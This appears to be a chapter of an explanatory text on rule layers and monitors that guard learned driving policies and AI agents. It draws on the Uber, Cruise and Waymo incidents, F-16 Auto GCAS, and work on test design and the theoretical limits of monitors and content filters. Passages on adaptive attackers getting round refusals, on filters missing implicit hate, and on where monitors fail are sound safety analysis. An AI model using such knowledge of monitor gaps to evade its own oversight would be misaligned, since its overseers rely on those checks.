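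## What the rules depend on: perception and records

The rule "stop for a pedestrian in the road" takes effect only after another component has classified something in the road as a pedestrian. In a car or robot, that component is nearly always a perception system, a set of mostly learned models. It turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a speed. The proofs described earlier assume that this list is correct.

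### From a wrong reading to a wrong verdict

In the RSS example, two cars travel at 20 m/s, and the rear car needs a gap of 40 metres if it can brake at 4 m/s². The table shows how perception errors could make that rule and similar ones give wrong results.

| What perception gets wrong | How the layer misses a danger | How it intervenes needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | It has no distance to check, because perception missed a stationary car | It brakes for a car that isn't there |
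| Class | It expects a pedestrian to stay put, because perception took her for a parked vehicle | It brakes for a plastic bag that perception took for an animal |
| Speed | The car ahead is doing 17 metres per second, but perception reports 20, so the rule asks for 40 metres instead of 47 | The car ahead is doing 20, but perception reports 17, so the rule asks for 47 metres instead of 40 |
| Age of the data | A half-second-old reading puts a stationary lorry 70 metres away when it is now 60, and the rule requires 65 | It brakes for a pedestrian who has already left the road |

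Many perception errors don't change a safety rule's verdict, and Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, count an error as safety-relevant only if it does. Our car should brake when the true gap is 35 metres. It still brakes if perception reports 30 metres but not if perception reports 45, so only the second error is safety-relevant.

A wrong verdict leads to a collision only in some traffic situations, so Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error is dangerous. For German motorways, they calculate that the error rate must stay below 1 in 100,000 to limit collisions to one per million hours. The multiplication assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. That is doubtful, since darkness and heavy rain make both errors and dangerous situations more common.

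In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) ran three perception systems on recorded drives, compared the results with hand-labelled objects, and estimated how much braking or steering each error would demand. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. Many of the errors rated critical were false alarms, because the test ignores lanes. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were not in the vehicle's path.

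Kaul and colleagues also found long-lasting errors. One system reported a nonexistent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Responding to it would never have required hard braking, but would have slowed the car by a total of 26 kilometres per hour over that period. Another system missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds.

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and engineers set the threshold above which it counts as real. Lowering the threshold means the detector misses fewer real objects but reports more phantoms, objects that aren't there, and the safety rules depend on that choice. In Kaul and colleagues' tests, a system that combined lidar with cameras reported 3,440 phantom cars and missed 3,865 real ones, while a lidar-only system reported 36,239 phantoms and missed 3,252 real cars. These figures don't establish which system is better,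 because all the systems used the same threshold even though their scores aren't directly comparable.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the software's records to establish that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

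The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then several more times as one or the other, and finally as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. She was walking across the lanes, and for more than four seconds no prediction put her in the car's path. The software also assumed no destination for pedestrians away from a crossing, so even the right class might not have been enough at first to predict her path.

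When the software first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so a correct prediction at that moment would still have let it stop just in time.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but a hand-written rule delayed braking for one second. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator was supposed to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator had been looking down, towards where she kept her phone, and the system did not alert her when the delay began.

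After the delay, another rule allowed the car to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 miles per hour. Removing the delay alone would therefore have changed little. By a rough calculation, braking to the software's limits as soon as it recognised the danger would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 miles per hour. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, to keep the ride smooth. Without that limit, applying the full 7 m/s² at once would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 miles per hour, so the limit mattered more than the one-second delay.

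The NTSB concluded that withholding the brakes when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Both changes make the rules less dependent on the detector being right, without requiring a better detector.

### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

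On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. According to the recall report Cruise filed the following month, the software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over out of traffic, when the taxi should have stayed where it was.

The rule was dangerous because it moved the car as though an uncertain classification were certain. Pulling over is a sensible response to a side scrape, and a test that supplied the correct type of collision would have revealed no problem with the rule. A safer rule might forbid the car to move after any collision until the software had accounted for every person it had just detected nearby. Some cars would then block a lane after trivial bumps, which pulling over is meant to prevent.

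### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the signal ends. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, that covers 3,067 vehicles.

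Waymo's cars also have features that keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. These features caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the path.

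The cause Waymo recognised was therefore a combination of prediction and priorities. The car had begun to yield to the bus, so Waymo was not describing a failure to see it. A new prediction method wrongly indicated that the car was blocking the bus, and the software then prioritised moving out of the way over staying put. Waymo's remedy reversed that order. Waymo didn't specify in the filing which of these features people wrote by hand and which were learned, but with any rule layer, an update to a learned component can change how often a rule applies, and which of two rules takes precedence, without anyone editing the rules.

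Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. One had a different immediate cause, a remote worker's wrong answer, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils. The car sent the worker, who was in Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

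Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator is examining happened after November 2025. The regulator is investigating what caused them and whether the remedy was adequate. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Citations are an imperfect count of violations, because someone has to record the violation and issue the citation.

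Two other Waymo recalls differ in how far perception was at fault. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping, so the fault was in its response. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into motorway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, they failed to recognise signs closing a ramp. Near San Francisco, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. If it was both, better perception alone would not have kept the cars out of the lane.

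### Giving the checker its own evidence

A checker that uses the policy's own perception shares its mistakes. The guard around the TFv6 driving model relies mostly on the model's perception, so it has this problem. Separate perception software helps less if both systems use the same camera, since mud on the lens affects both, or if both learned from the same recordings, since both may fail on a kind of vehicle that never appeared in them. A team can also build the same wrong assumption into both the planner and the checker, such as that pedestrians use crossings, and no extra sensor will reveal that mistake.

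Uber's test car, a Volvo, came from the factory with a separate automatic emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated the Tempe collision with that system on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the system's sensors worked perfectly, so the true odds may have been worse. But the system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, and even a modest loss of speed would usually have given her time to get out of the way.

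Uber and Volvo had practical reasons for switching off the Volvo system during automated driving. Both sets of radar used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one of two conflicting commands. Adding an independent checker therefore means redesigning whatever the two systems share. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available in that mode, which the NTSB considered an added layer of safety.

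A second complete perception system is expensive, needs powerful processors that are hard to certify, and can make the car drive worse. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false detections of both. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) proposes a cheaper two-part monitor that only looks for errors in the main system's list of objects.

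The sensor check divides the ground around the car into a grid and marks the cells where lidar pulses have hit something above the road. It then compares the grid with the list of objects. Occupied cells that no listed object covers suggest a missed object, and a listed object with no occupied cells suggests a phantom. The check doesn't try to identify obstacles, so it needs no learned model, but it also can't correct a wrong class.

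The grid also limits how small an error the check can find. In the worst case, an object's reported position can be off by √2 times the sum of the cell size and the safety margin, plus an allowance for measurement error, without the check detecting it. With 20-centimetre cells and a 30-centimetre margin, that is 71 centimetres plus the allowance. Buerkle and colleagues want to catch errors of about a metre, which is enough to put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb. Smaller cells or margins would allow the check to find smaller errors but cause more false alarms. The check is reliable only for objects reported as farther away than they are. Buerkle and colleagues accept this because an object reported as too close only makes the car more cautious.

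The plausibility check tests whether an object's reported motion is physically possible. If perception reports that a car is travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, but its position advances by only 8.5 metres in half a second instead of the expected 10, the reported speed is probably wrong. Over a tenth of a second the discrepancy would be only 30 centimetres, which could be measurement noise, so a constant error is easier to catch over a longer interval. Sudden errors are easier to catch over a short interval, because a jump in reported speed from 10 to 13 metres per second within a tenth of a second would require the car to accelerate at about three times the acceleration due to gravity.

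A check of this kind might have helped in Tempe, where the software repeatedly predicted that an object would stay still and then found it somewhere else. But the check would have needed the object's history from before each change of class, which Uber's software discarded. Both parts of the monitor also rely on measurements that can fail. In Buerkle and colleagues' design, the plausibility check uses positions from the perception system it is checking.

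### Wider margins and stopping in time

Engineers can also leave the perception system unchanged and assume that its measurements are somewhat wrong. Our rear car would need a gap of 48 metres instead of 40 to allow for an error of 3 metres per second in the front car's speed and 1 metre in its position. It would have to keep this extra fifth of space on every drive, even when the measurements are right, and other drivers will often pull into the gap. A wider margin also doesn't help when the perception system misses an object, because the layer then has no distance to add the margin to.

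With a monitor, the car can wait to widen its margins until there is a reason to. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that once the monitor finds an error, the planning rules could assume the worst about the faulty value. If the speed of the car ahead is implausible, for instance, our car could treat it as stationary and require a gap of 65 metres until the readings are plausible again. It would slow down while the object is still some way off.

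Fail-closed behaviour is harder for a car than for the delivery robot, which stops if its sensors send nothing for 2 seconds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 72 metres in that time. A shorter limit would make it brake for every brief interruption, with other cars close behind. Stopping in a motorway lane can also be dangerous, so a car that has lost some of its sensors may be safer slowing gradually and using the others to reach the hard shoulder.

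The danger of needless braking depends mainly on how long it lasts and how closely others follow. Oboril and colleagues calculated the effect of a phantom object making a car brake at 8 m/s² on a motorway at 130 kilometres per hour. A phantom lasting one second could cause a crash with serious injuries only if the next car was less than 20 metres, or about half a second, behind. They therefore treat false alarms on motorways as a much smaller danger than missed objects.

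This counts against rules like Uber's delay, because waiting one second filters out the shortest false alarms, which are the least likely to cause a serious crash, and also delays the response to real emergencies. But Oboril and colleagues considered only severe collisions in one set of German motorway traffic, so their result doesn't show that sudden braking is acceptable. A taxi that often brakes unnecessarily will injure some standing or unbelted passengers and cause minor collisions. Frequent false braking could also lead engineers to weaken the rule, as pilots' dislike of false pull-ups could have led them to switch off Auto GCAS.

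### Reading facts from records

A rule for a software agent can often avoid perception. To test whether a customer owns order 4417, the layer reads the shop's database and gets the same answer every time. For the shop's purposes, the database record determines who owns the order, whereas a lidar reading only measures whether a pedestrian is on the road and can be wrong.

A record is good evidence only if the agent can't write it. If an agent could edit the field "manager approved", it could satisfy a rule requiring approval by filling in the field, even if no manager had approved. The same applies to anything an outsider can change, such as the name a customer types into a profile.

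Records go out of date as well. Suppose a shop allows one refund per order, and its rule layer reads a copy of the database that updates once a minute. Two refund requests for the same order, ten seconds apart, could both pass because the copy would not yet show the first refund. The database can prevent this by checking the condition and recording the refund as a single indivisible step, so that the second request has to wait and then fails. A car has no equivalent remedy, because a pedestrian can keep moving while the car's software checks whether to brake.

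The advantage is smaller for fields that describe the physical world. "Delivered" usually means that a courier scanned a parcel, perhaps at the wrong house. A bank balance is whatever the bank's ledger records, but the stock level in a warehouse system is an estimate of what is on the shelves. A rule that uses the stock level can be wrong for the same reason as one that uses lidar, although the error is likely to do less harm and leaves more time to correct it.

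The advantage disappears when the fact exists only in free text. When a customer presses a button labelled "Refund £80 to my card", the click leaves a record that a rule can test, but if the customer writes "fine, but only if it arrives before Friday", somebody has to interpret what they agreed to. If a language model reads the message and sets the field "consent" to true, the rule that tests the field is still hand-written, but its result now depends on the model's interpretation.

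Engineers can often restore a reliable fact by asking for it in a fixed form, as LeanGuard does with its separate record of confirmations. This adds a step for the customer, and it works only for facts that somebody can state in advance and has a reason to state truthfully. For example, a fraudster will tick "yes" on a form that asks whether a payment is for a genuine bill.

Intent and the meaning of documents are even harder for a rule to check. A rule can establish that an employee opened a customer's file, that she had permission and that the customer has an open complaint, but not whether she opened the file to deal with the complaint or out of curiosity. It can test whether a contract has a signature and an expiry date, but not whether the phrase "reasonable notice" allows the company to cancel the contract tomorrow. A lawyer could answer that question once and record the answer in a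 database, which would make every later check exact and easy.

The entry would be only as accurate as the lawyer's reading, however reliably the database stored it. In Austin, too, a remote worker gave Waymo's car a yes-or-no answer to a precise question. A log of the exchange would correctly show that the worker answered "No", but that answer was wrong because the bus still had its stop arms out.

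## Measuring how many failures a rule layer removes

If a policy and its rule layer use the same camera, fog can make both fail at once. The harm that gets past the layer therefore depends on how well the rules work in the particular situations where the policy goes wrong:

remaining harm = policy's failure rate × chance that the rules miss, given that the policy has failed

The second factor is one minus the catch rate. The formula leaves out any harm the layer itself causes, for example by braking in front of a lorry. Filling it in from two separate tests works only if the rules are no more likely to miss a hazard when the policy has also failed. The two tests might measure the policy's failure rate on the road and the rules' miss rate on a track where engineers stage hazards.

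Suppose a car meets a million hazards, a tenth of them in fog. The rules miss 55% of the hazards in fog and 5% of those in clear weather, or 10% overall. The policy mishandles 1,000 of the million, 900 of them in fog. Multiplying 1,000 by 10% predicts 100 accidents. The actual number is 500, which is 55% of 900 plus 5% of 100.

Measuring both rates separately for fog and clear weather would give the right answer here only because nothing else links the two kinds of failure. If both systems also tend to miss people in dark clothing, multiplying the rates will still underestimate how often both fail together. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) split driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at a junction, whether it is going faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They use recordings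 of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states, then add the chances that perception overlooks a hazard or detects it late. The resulting accident rate can differ between driving conditions.

### When the policy improves

The catch rate also changes when engineers retrain the policy, even if the rules stay the same. Suppose a policy makes 100 harmful proposals in a test, and the rules don't cover 20 of them.

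| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the rules cover | 80 | 10 |
| Failures the rules do not cover | 20 | 20 |
| Failures the rules stop | 72 | 9 |
| Catch rate | 72% | 30% |
| Remaining harm | 28 | 21 |

The rules still stop 90% of the failures they cover, but the overall catch rate has fallen because most of the failures that retraining removed were ones the rules covered. Anyone who assumed the old catch rate would expect about 8 harmful failures to get through, when the true number is 21.

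*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) uses separate measures to evaluate a layer. Safety gain compares the system with and without the layer, and here it falls from 72 to 9. Residual hazard compares the system with the layer to an ideal system, and it falls from 28 to 21. A passenger cares about the residual hazard, while an engineer deciding whether to keep the layer also needs to know the safety gain, which is negative if the layer does more harm than good. A third measure, availability cost, is how much useful operation is lost because of the layer.

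Retraining can even make the whole system more dangerous. If it had removed the same 70 failures but introduced 10 new ones that the rules don't cover, the policy alone would fail 40 times instead of 100. But 31 of those failures would get past the rules, up from 28.

*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) found this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a monitor with no learned components used lidar to estimate the distance and relative speed of whatever was ahead. If the car came too close to stop, the monitor triggered emergency braking. The team saved five versions of the network during training and tested each on 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds.

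The team recorded every trip without the monitor, then replayed it with the monitor unable to brake until two seconds before the crash. It counted a save only if the monitor prevented that crash. Repeating each trip with the monitor on throughout would have been misleading, because a needless early stop could keep the car from ever meeting the hazard it had crashed into before.

| Traffic and network version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Catch rate | Crashes per km, with monitor |
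|---|---|---|---|
| Basic traffic, version 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| Basic traffic, version 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Basic traffic, version 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, version 5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

With twice as many vehicles on the road, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did. The monitor reversed their order at all four traffic levels, although the difference in basic traffic was too small to mean much. Applying version 2's catch rate to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

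Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that such "nasty surprises" can happen, but they don't estimate how common they are. Even their best network crashed every three or four kilometres in basic traffic, and a mature car might behave differently. The monitor reduced crashes for every version, but it couldn't have caused any in this test because its false alarms never braked the car.

They conclude that engineers must test the policy and the monitor together after every change to the policy. This takes far more driving than measuring the two rates separately, but a measured catch rate covers only the mistakes that one policy happened to make. A safety proof for the checker still survives retraining because it covers every command that any policy could issue, as long as its assumptions hold.

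A falling catch rate can mean that training has worked. The simulated rover described earlier learned from the proposals that its rule layer rejected, which specifically removes the failures that the layer catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make its catch rate fall more steeply. It probably would, but the remaining harm matters more than the catch rate.

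### False interventions when hazards are rare

Suppose one in 100,000 of a policy's decisions is hazardous, and the rules wrongly intervene in 0.1% of the harmless ones. The rules will then intervene needlessly about 100 times for each hazardous decision. If the policy makes ten decisions a second, a needless intervention will occur about every 100 seconds. Engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.001% to get one needless intervention per hazardous decision.

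The ratio of needless interventions to failures stopped gets worse as the policy improves. At one hazard per 100,000 decisions, the 100 failures in our retraining example would come from 10 million decisions. The rules would have intervened needlessly about 10,000 times, or 139 times for every failure they stopped. After retraining, harmless decisions are as common as before but the rules stop only 9 failures, so there are about 1,100 needless interventions for each failure stopped.

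The layer still prevents 9 of 30 harmful failures, although an engineer reading the log might conclude that it had become useless. Whether to keep it depends on the consequences of each needless intervention. If each one delays a delivery robot by a second, 10,000 of them add up to less than three hours, a small delay for avoiding nine accidents. If each is an emergency stop on a motorway, they could easily cause more than nine accidents.

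The monitor in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although several in a row may have had the same cause. Few passengers would accept a car that braked that often. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but probably also the catch rate, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

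### Evidence from the F-16

The US Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, offers rare evidence from years of service, although it guards human pilots rather than a learned policy. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014, and the US Navy will soon start installing it on two of its own aircraft types, according to Aviation Week (2026).

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that six earlier warning systems did not change the F-16's accident rate. They gave warnings so early that pilots ignored them or switched the systems off. A warning also can't help a pilot who has passed out. A rule layer can therefore detect a hazard and raise an alarm without preventing the accident, so its catch rate should count only the accidents it prevents.

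Auto GCAS takes control only once pilots would no longer find a recovery annoying. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) defines the "nuisance budget" as the time between that moment and the last moment at which the hardest pull-up would clear the ground. Hardly any pilot would deliberately keep diving into that period, so one who does almost certainly needs help. Waiting until then lets the system avoid most false alarms without working out what the pilot intends.

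#### Counting saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives a total of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*.

These totals don't give a catch rate, because they leave out any ground collisions that happened with the system on. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions. According to Lyons and colleagues, 98% is a design figure based on past accidents, so it describes failures by pilots who flew without the system. They warn that pilots who trust the system too much could fly more aggressively, which would make the old accidents a poor guide. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the laboratory, says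 the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16s that carry it, which suggests that few have happened.

The catch rate also depends on which accidents one counts. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of all F-16 losses to ground collisions and 24% to mid-air collisions, which Auto GCAS does not prevent. A system that stopped 98% of ground collisions would prevent at most 49% of losses. In 2017, engineers flight-tested a version that also covers mid-air collisions, but the aircraft lack a suitable data link for sharing their positions.

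#### Counting nuisances

There is much less evidence on needless interventions. Fighter Sweep reports one test-squadron pilot's informal count of three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 flight hours, plus one while strafing (firing at targets on the ground). More than 600 Air Force F-16s had the system by 2019. If, for illustration, each flew 200 hours a year, this rate would produce 360 nuisance pull-ups a year. The laboratory's count up to 2020 averages fewer than two saves a year, so there would be about 200 nuisance pull-ups for each aircraft saved.

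This estimate is very rough, since a test pilot's flying may not be typical. But if it is roughly right, pilots accept a layer whose interventions are nearly all unnecessary. In interviews with 15 test pilots, Lyons and colleagues found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms was the main reason they trusted it. One unnecessary intervention in 300 hours may be too rare to bother pilots, even if such interventions far outnumber real saves.

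Preventing a learned policy's failures is harder than what Auto GCAS does. Auto GCAS can locate the ground from a terrain map, but a rule layer for a car also has to deal with pedestrians and other cars, which move. The pilot errors that Auto GCAS guards against, such as blacking out or becoming disoriented, end in a dive that the system can predict. A learned policy can fail in many more ways, and retraining changes the mix of failures.

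### Designing a fair test

A sound test runs the same policy through the same scenarios with the layer off and on. The runs without the layer show the policy's failure rate, and the runs with it show how much harm remains and how much task success is lost. The software should also log every proposal the layer rejects, so testers can replay those moments without the layer and see which interventions were unnecessary. With dangerous machines, the runs without the layer have to take place in simulation.

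*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends that papers about driving systems report what triggers a safety layer, how often it intervenes, and how it affects progress, comfort and traffic violations. Without these details, a safety layer can hide a weak policy. Suppose two cars each crash on 5 of 1,000 routes. Without its safety layer, the first car's policy would have crashed on 6 routes, so the layer prevented one crash. The second car's policy would have crashed on 500, so its layer prevented 495. Both cars have the same score, but if a software update lowers the second layer's catch rate from 99% to 98%, the second car will crash on 10 routes instead of 5.

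An evaluation should measure harm independently of the rules it is testing. LeanGuard, for example, also used a language model to compare each conversation with the company's written policy.

Rule writers should also finish before they see the test cases, which did not happen with AgentSpec. Randomly splitting a benchmark into cases for writing rules and cases for testing them only partly solves this, because near-copies of a case can end up in both sets. For example, a rule against pouring water on a laptop will probably also work for a phone. A harder test withholds a whole kind of hazard from the rule writers, such as everything involving heat, and measures how many of those cases the rules still stop.

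If people have a reason to get round the rules, a fixed list of attacks is not enough. Testers should let an attacker read the refusals, change the attack and try again, and should report how often the attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts. The RoboGuard evaluation partly did this by including an attacker who could read the layer's internal state and adapt.

Small tests can make a flawed layer look perfect. RoboGuard's test used ten safe tasks, and a layer that wrongly blocked 26% of safe tasks would still get through that many without an error about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, a team would need about 300 safe tasks with none wrongly blocked. Catch rates are also hard to measure precisely once the policy is good, because few failures remain to measure them on. If the rules stop 9 of 30 failures, the true catch rate could plausibly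 be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

### Auditing what the tests leave out

Even a large, carefully run test covers only the hazards its designers thought of. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much existing safety benchmarks for tool-using agents leave out. Their method, SafeAudit, turns a benchmark into safety rules and then searches for dangerous situations that those rules do not prevent.

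For each test case in the benchmark, a language model writes a "MUST" or "MUST NOT" rule that stops the agent from behaving unsafely in that case. Software then picks a small set of rules that covers as many cases as possible, and people remove duplicates. By construction, applying these rules one after another leaves none of the benchmark's own cases unsafe.

Another model then generates new cases with the same tools. It first lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might trigger and how each could go wrong. For example, an agent might find several people with the same name and silently pick one, or send money to an outdated account number. The model then turns each pattern into requests from different users, such as a finance chief running a payroll or a charity treasurer paying out grants. The user need not be malicious. In the main comparison, the team generated 500 cases for each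 environment, 20 for each of 25 patterns.

Finally, the software adds the rules to the agent's prompt one at a time and drops each new case as soon as a learned judge rates the agent's behaviour safe. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20% of the new cases were still unsafe after the last rule. An agent could therefore have a rule for every danger in a benchmark and still often act dangerously with the same tools.

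This percentage doesn't measure how often an enforced rule layer would miss unsafe cases, because SafeAudit puts its rules in the prompt. A case can stay unsafe either because no rule covers it or because the model ignored a rule that does. To separate the two causes, an engineer could write the rules as code and run the recorded tool calls through them. Any unsafe call that passed would be one the rules don't cover.

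Other features of the method could bias the figure in either direction. The software drops a case after a single safe result, so an agent that got lucky once counts as protected. The percentage also depends on which cases the generating model produces, and nobody knows how often those cases occur in real use. The main comparison used small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and stronger models might follow the rules more reliably.

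Chen and colleagues don't claim to find every gap, and the uncovered share kept rising as they generated more cases. An engineer can write a new rule for each gap that an audit finds, but then somebody has to generate a fresh set of cases to measure how well the new rules work.

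## What rule layers miss and how they are got round

Some failures get past a rule layer because nobody has written the right rule yet, while others would get past any rule of the same kind. Theorists have worked out exactly some of the limits on what such rules can catch, starting with the simplest layer, a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts it before it breaks a rule.

### What a monitor can enforce

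Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that works by halting the system can enforce only safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. "The agent never sends a message after reading a private file" is a safety property. An agent breaks this rule at a definite step, so the monitor can halt it just before that step.

A promise that something good will happen, such as "every customer who pays gets served", is never broken at a particular step. However long a customer has waited, the seller might still serve her next, so a monitor never has grounds to halt the seller, and halting wouldn't get her served anyway. In Schneider's version of this example, the monitor can at most stop the seller from doing anything except serving her once she has paid, and a seller who stops working obeys that rule. For the same reason, a guard on tool calls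 can't make an agent offer compensation to a stranded passenger.

Adding a deadline doesn't always make a rule enforceable. "Every customer gets a reply within 60 seconds" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. But the monitor can't enforce it by halting the agent, because the 60 seconds would still run out.

A layer that can edit actions as well as halt the program can enforce more rules than one that can only halt it. Suppose every refund needs a matching ledger entry, and the agent pays the refund first. A monitor that can only halt has to either block the refund or let it through with no guarantee that the entry will follow. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, describe a third option. The layer holds the refund back but reports to the agent that it has gone through. It releases both the refund and the entry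 once the agent writes the entry, and if the agent never does, no money is paid. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

This works only for actions that the layer can delay. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, it can't withhold an email until it has seen the reply. The layer also needs a point at which the program's actions so far satisfy the rule. If a program must close every file it opens but always opens a new one before closing the previous one, that point may never come, and the layer would hold back the program's actions for ever.

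Secrecy is harder still to enforce, because nobody can judge it from one run. Suppose an office chatbot must not reveal who is about to lose their job, and its rule layer blocks any reply that confirms a name on the list. An employee asks whether Alice is on the list and gets a refusal. If the chatbot answers "no" about everyone who is safe, the employee can infer that Alice is on the list, even though the refusal doesn't say so. Detecting this leak requires comparing the run with others in which the employee asked about somebody else.

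*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general account of such policies, which are conditions on the whole set of a system's possible runs. It also shows that removing permitted behaviour can break secrecy. A system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit can meet the paper's secrecy policy, since any output is possible whatever the secret is. Restricting the system to always output the secret bit adds no new behaviour but makes it leak. A rule layer that only blocks things can therefore cause a leak, as the chatbot's did.

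In practice, engineers enforce a stricter rule that they can check one run at a time. For example, the chatbot could refuse every question about job losses, including harmless ones. FORGE, the layer that tracks where an agent's information came from, likewise blocks an email that might depend on secret data, even if it doesn't.

### Judging meaning by form

A pattern checks the form of a text or command, not the harm it can do to a reader or a computer. According to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Twitch's AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% on two datasets of implicit hate. Implicit hate expresses contempt without the usual slurs, so a filter has few words to match.

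Learned filters can have the same weakness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services relied too heavily on words that name a group of people. The services often blocked harmless text that mentioned a group, including replies arguing against hate, and missed hateful text that used positive words or unfamiliar names for its target.

A better filter would make fewer of these mistakes. Two lines of theory ask whether any filter could avoid them altogether.

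#### The argument from undecidability

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that a perfect filter is impossible under four premises:

1. The language model can output any finite text.
2. The filter is a computer program that always reaches a verdict.
3. The filter must block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one.
4. The policy is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly sort every possible text into forbidden and permitted.

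The conclusion follows because a perfect filter would be the program that the fourth premise rules out. Amer and colleagues also show that every filter for such a policy is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could add corrections for them and get a perfect filter. A filter that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many harmless texts.

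The argument's force depends mostly on whether policies that people care about are undecidable. The policy "Block any program that would delete the user's files" is undecidable. A program might run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation finishes. To judge that program, the filter has to know whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question in every case. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) had earlier applied a more general result, Rice's theorem, to language models. The theorem is that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written.

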